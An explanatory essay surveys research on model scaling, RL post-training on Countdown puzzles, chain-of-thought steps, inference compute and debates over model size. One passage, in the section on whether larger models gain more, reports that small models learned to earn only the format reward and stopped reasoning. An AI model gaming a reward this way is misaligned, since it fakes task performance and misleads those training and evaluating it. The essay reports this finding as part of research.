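In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested the effect of variety on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's pattern, A × B × C + D. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

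An existing public training set covered these patterns very unevenly. Almost half of its puzzles had only three numbers, and 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared in a sample of 10,000. Park and colleagues built a balanced set with up to 4,000 puzzles for each pattern. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was much less accurate when they trained it on the existing set than on the balanced one, and it never learned most four-number patterns reliably from the existing set.

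They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random selections of patterns. One of three runs succeeded with 30% of the patterns, two with 40%, and all three with 50%. All three runs failed when the training set had every pattern except some of the hardest, so variety alone was not enough. There were very few runs, but model size was the same in all of them.

### Reinforcement learning on number puzzles

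In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This lets the model improve without anyone showing it a worked solution. Park and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 this way on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

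| Parameters | Five numbers, before training | Five numbers, after | Six numbers, before | Six numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 68% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 3% | 68% | 0% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 8% | 75% | 2% | 45% |

Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's score on five-number puzzles by 66 points. Without that training, the largest model scored only 6 points higher than the smallest. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model come from its best stage of training, and its five-number score had dropped to 61% by the end.

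Solving a puzzle once in 32 attempts is a lenient standard. After training, the smallest model succeeded on 36% of its individual attempts at five-number puzzles and solved only 13% of the puzzles on every attempt.

A model might solve longer puzzles by repeating a method it already knows, so Park and colleagues also tested new patterns of the same length. They removed A/B + C and 14 related patterns from the training set, then gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each of ten puzzles per missing pattern. On puzzles that call for A/B + C/D, it used that pattern correctly 24 times in 10,240 attempts before training and 7,159 times afterwards. For (A/B + C)/D, the count rose only from 0 to 21. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to unseen patterns, but very unevenly.

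### The lookahead bottleneck

One solution in Countdown is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. A model writes from left to right, so it must write "8 ÷" before the harder part in brackets. Starting with "8 ÷" works only if the other three numbers can make one third. In (8 ÷ 3 + 4) × 3 = 20, the model can write the longer part before choosing what to do with the result. Park and colleagues use the term "lookahead bottleneck" for the difficulty of choosing an operation before working out what follows it.

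The next table shows how often each model was right when it used a four-number pattern in which division is done last.

| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Longer part first | (A ÷ B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Longer part last | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Larger models seem to have had less trouble when the longer part came last. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's results in that case varied widely between training runs, so it is uncertain whether size helped.

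Park and colleagues checked their explanation by changing the notation so that the model writes every operation before both of its numbers, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). All shapes then require looking ahead, and the difference between "longer part first" and "longer part last" mostly disappeared.

Park and colleagues also trained a model to imitate correct solutions. It learned the patterns with the longer part last before it learned the others, whereas under reinforcement learning the order was reversed. They describe the bottleneck as fundamental to models that write one token at a time, but this result suggests that it depends heavily on the training method. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model has written, whereas imitation supplies them. But imitation worked less well overall. The model solved 33% of five-number puzzles at least once, compared with 68% after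 reinforcement learning.

### How complete written steps must be

A chain of thought can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar steps. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how many of those steps the training data must include. In one task, the model finds the length of the longest rising sequence in a list. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, the length of 3, 4, 5. The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers, and the test lists had 10. In another task, the model counts the routes along a row of squares, using moves of one to three squares, when some squares are blocked. It trained on rows of 20 and 40 squares and was tested on rows of 30.

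Wang and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers from scratch for these two tasks. For a third task, in which the model works out hidden equations from examples and applies them to new values, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answers only, familiar | Answers only, shifted | Full steps, familiar | Full steps, shifted |
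|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest rising sequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting routes | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Hidden equations, first version | 39 | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| Hidden equations, second version | 49 | 13 | 95 | 91 |

In the first two tasks, the models trained on problems of two lengths and were tested on a length in between. The models that learned only from answers failed, even though the test problems were shorter than some they had trained on. More data of the same kind did not solve this. With 10 million examples, these models were nearly perfect on the familiar lengths but only about 30% accurate on the new one.

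Solutions with missing steps helped much less than complete ones. When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the training solutions, models trained on solutions that kept at least 70% of the steps still did better on problems of new lengths than models trained on answers alone. Keeping only 30% to 50% harmed performance there. A model trained on incomplete solutions has to learn to skip varying numbers of steps, which may not carry over to problems of another length.

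Each complete step also repeated the earlier results it depended on, so the model did not have to find them far back in the text. These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and a large language model may be able to fill in some missing steps from its earlier training.

### More computation per answer

A model can use inference compute to produce a longer chain of thought, make several attempts, or search among partial solutions. A model with a fourteenth as many active parameters as a larger one can make about 14 attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one, if their answers are equally long.

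Suppose the smaller model's attempts are independent and a reliable checker can pick out a correct one. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 14 is correct is 77%. At 1% per attempt, that chance falls to 13%, and if the model can never solve the problem, extra attempts don't help.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that more inference compute can substitute for more parameters. When total computation was matched, a small model with more inference compute could outperform one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. The best way to use the inference compute depended on the problem's difficulty, and adjusting the method to each problem was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and choosing the best.

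A newer study, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), found that larger models still solve larger and harder problems. It tested five sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each. These models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Success rates fell exponentially as problems grew, much as the horizon formula predicts for long tasks, but the problem size a model could handle rose as a power law in its parameter count.

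However, larger models showed little sign of needing fewer tokens. If two models write equally long answers, the one with ten times as many parameters costs about ten times as much to run. The smaller model is therefore cheaper for problems both can solve, while harder problems may justify the larger one.

Extra attempts help more when the answers are easy to check. A program can test a Countdown solution, but no simple program can judge the appeal of a travel plan or the quality of a business report. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, argues that a better base model may be more useful for such open-ended tasks, because a search has no clear target. It adds that a larger model may produce more varied attempts and judge them more accurately, so size and inference compute can also reinforce each other.

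### Running the same layers again

A looped, or recurrent, Transformer feeds the output of its layers back into the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This lets it do more computation without writing out any steps.

Running the same 12 layers four times gives a model 48 rounds of calculation with the parameters of only 12 layers. This saves memory, but it takes about as much computation as an ordinary 48-layer model. In principle, looping lets a model complete more dependent steps in one pass without adding parameters.

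Extra rounds help only if the model learns to use them during training, which Pruthi's deeper models did not seem to do. Isolating the effect of looping would require comparing a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same number of parameters. Testing whether looping is the best use of computation would also require an ordinary model that uses as much computation per token as the looped one.

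### Do larger models gain more from the other causes?

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, which gives larger models an advantage at the start. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown model solved three-number puzzles in 2% of its attempts, and the 7-billion-parameter model in 10%. With four independent attempts per puzzle, the smaller model would succeed at least once on about 8% of puzzles and the larger on about 34%.

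Park and colleagues gave models 0.1 points for writing an answer in the right format and another 0.9 if it was correct. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters often learned to earn only the format points and stopped reasoning, while the largest did not. Allowing the smallest model 16 attempts per puzzle early in training helped it overcome this problem. By the same calculation, 16 attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 28%, close to the larger model's 34% with four attempts. More attempts in training could therefore replace some of the benefit of size.

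The same pattern appears in tool use. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward schemes. Under every scheme, the larger models learned faster and more steadily and reached higher success rates. The differences between sizes grew during training, so the effects of model size and training were not simply additive.

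That advantage seems to shrink as models grow. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more mathematics from a given amount of computation or data, but that each increase in size improved this efficiency by less. The results suggested that this efficiency has an upper limit, however large the model.

Small models can catch up with larger ones if they train for longer. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that small models in the ProRLv2 project rivalled larger ones in mathematics, coding and logic after extensive reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that a larger model would gain less from the same training.

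Small and large models can gain similar amounts when both have a reasonable chance of success. In the test that replaced words with pictures, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 26 points higher than the ordinary version at 4 billion parameters and 24 points higher at 8 billion. Training on multi-turn tool use added about 5 points to Qwen3 at both 8 and 32 billion parameters. Size may therefore matter most when a task is so hard that a small model rarely succeeds. These comparisons cover too few sizes to show how hard a task must be for this to happen, and none includes the largest models.

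### Smaller models that overtake larger ones

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher and co-founder of Adaption Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on her essay, her examples include Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforming Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforming BLOOM with 176 billion. She also finds a wider trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models.

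Anecdotal reports about newer models support her view. *When will language models be good enough?* cites many accounts of open models that run on home computers and, with a good harness, are nearly as useful as the leading coding agents of late 2025.

This is good evidence that parameter count alone is a poor guide to ability. But Hooker's examples compare generations of models, so they do not show that adding parameters has stopped helping. They also mostly concern standard tests, which are weak evidence of performance on long or unfamiliar tasks.

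A smaller model can outperform a larger one without contradicting the scaling laws, because the loss they predict also depends on the amount of training data. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have about the same loss as one with 176 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The published constants give 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.99 for the larger, and the refitted constants give 2.02 and 2.00. Any improvement in data quality or later training could then put the smaller model ahead.

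Hooker made a stronger claim in an interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, saying "just making the model bigger is done". She still sees high returns from reinforcement learning and inference compute. In the controlled comparisons on running totals, planning and grid puzzles, larger models kept doing better, though mostly at sizes well below the largest in use. These results contradict the broad version of her claim about model size.

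The interviewer mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) still brings gains. Hooker replied that she did not expect anyone to quadruple the size of their model in the next year. She was predicting what developers will pay for, not saying that gains have plateaued, so she and Amodei could both be right.

### What is known about the size of leading models

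Public data are not enough to determine whether the leading companies have stopped enlarging their models. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). Erdil estimates from their speed and price that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

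Among 2026 models, reliable parameter counts exist mainly for open ones, such as the largest Qwen3.5 model (397 billion in total) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552 billion). GPT-6 Astra and the other leading closed models may be larger or smaller than GPT-4, so their improved scores don't support either Hooker's view that growth in size has ended or the view that it still drives progress.

### Whether scaling will be enough

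Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Transformer, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says that the field has returned to "the age of research again, just with big computers". Neither statement means that larger models no longer improve.

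The main argument for their view is that machines need far more experience than people to learn a task. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. LeCun favours systems that learn from video and other observations to predict the consequences of actions. These systems work with compressed descriptions instead of every pixel or word. A robot using one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen before.

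This evidence concerns unfamiliar situations, so it is more relevant to the limits of scaling than leaderboard scores. But it does not compare the two approaches at equal size and with equal data. GPT-6 Astra also handled new objects and layouts better than specialised robot policies, so success with unseen objects does not by itself favour LeCun's design. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, and steady progress on any one benchmark can neither prove nor disprove it.

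Defenders of scaling point out that predictions of its failure have repeatedly been wrong. The Transformer article itself finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Progress on ARC-AGI puzzles supports their case more than progress on old exams does, because the puzzles are designed to be unfamiliar. But successive releases differed in much more than size, so this progress makes a stronger case for continued investment in AI systems than for adding parameters.

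The defenders' theory, as stated in the influential essay *scaling hypothesis*, depends on data as well as network size. It suggests that networks learn superficial patterns from small or easy datasets, and that large networks learn more general methods when the problems are hard and varied enough. The Countdown results fit the part about data, since training failed without enough varied and difficult patterns. They don't show that a very large network is necessary, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve most of the new patterns.

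### The argument that models are far too small

The research company Q Labs takes the opposite view to Hooker's. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) compare language models with people in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. Hoffmann recommends one parameter for every 20 training tokens (words or word pieces). A person has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from roughly 200 million tokens, which is 500,000 synapses per token. By that measure, current models are ten million times too small for their data.

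The comparison is only suggestive. A synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, and the count of 200 million tokens excludes everything a person learns by seeing, touching and moving.

The experiments behind the argument appear in Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They address a practical problem, which is how to use more computation when a developer has run out of new text. Training a larger model on the same text many times eventually causes overfitting, in which the model learns accidental details of its training data and gets worse on new text. Their scaling law therefore adds two terms to Hoffmann's:

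L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × R)^b + overfitting − ensemble gain

U is the number of distinct training tokens, and R is the number of passes through them. The overfitting term grows with more passes and a larger model, and shrinks with more distinct tokens. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that start from different random values. Averaging cancels some of their individual errors, so adding models reduces overfitting, whereas enlarging a single model increases it.

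With 100 million tokens of text, an earlier method reached a loss of 3.35 at best, and more computation raised it again. Baron and colleagues brought the loss below 3.20 by using ensembles and by raising weight decay, which keeps parameters small, as model size and the number of passes over the text increased. The typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 3.5% to 4.1%. Poor training settings had caused part of the apparent limit on size. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes more generally that some older training methods fail to reach the loss that a network's data and design allow.

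From these results, Vegesna and colleagues project that with 10^29 operations of training computation, roughly 200,000 times what was used for Gopher, the best system for 5 trillion tokens would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's 250 billion. The largest single model in the experiments had 398 million parameters, and the largest dataset had 400 million tokens. The largest test of the method used 10^20 operations, so the projection extends the law to a billion times that much computation.

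The projected total also includes the parameters of every model in the ensemble. In the experiments, the best size for each model soon levelled off, and further computation went into training more models. An ensemble averages the predictions of separate models, so it adds no sequential computation for tasks that need a long chain of steps.

All of this evidence concerns loss on ordinary web text. It gives good reason to think that larger systems can get more out of limited data, but it includes no tests of tool use, planning or unfamiliar combinations. Lourie and colleagues found that loss is often a poor guide to task scores, so the benefit for these harder tasks would need to be tested directly.
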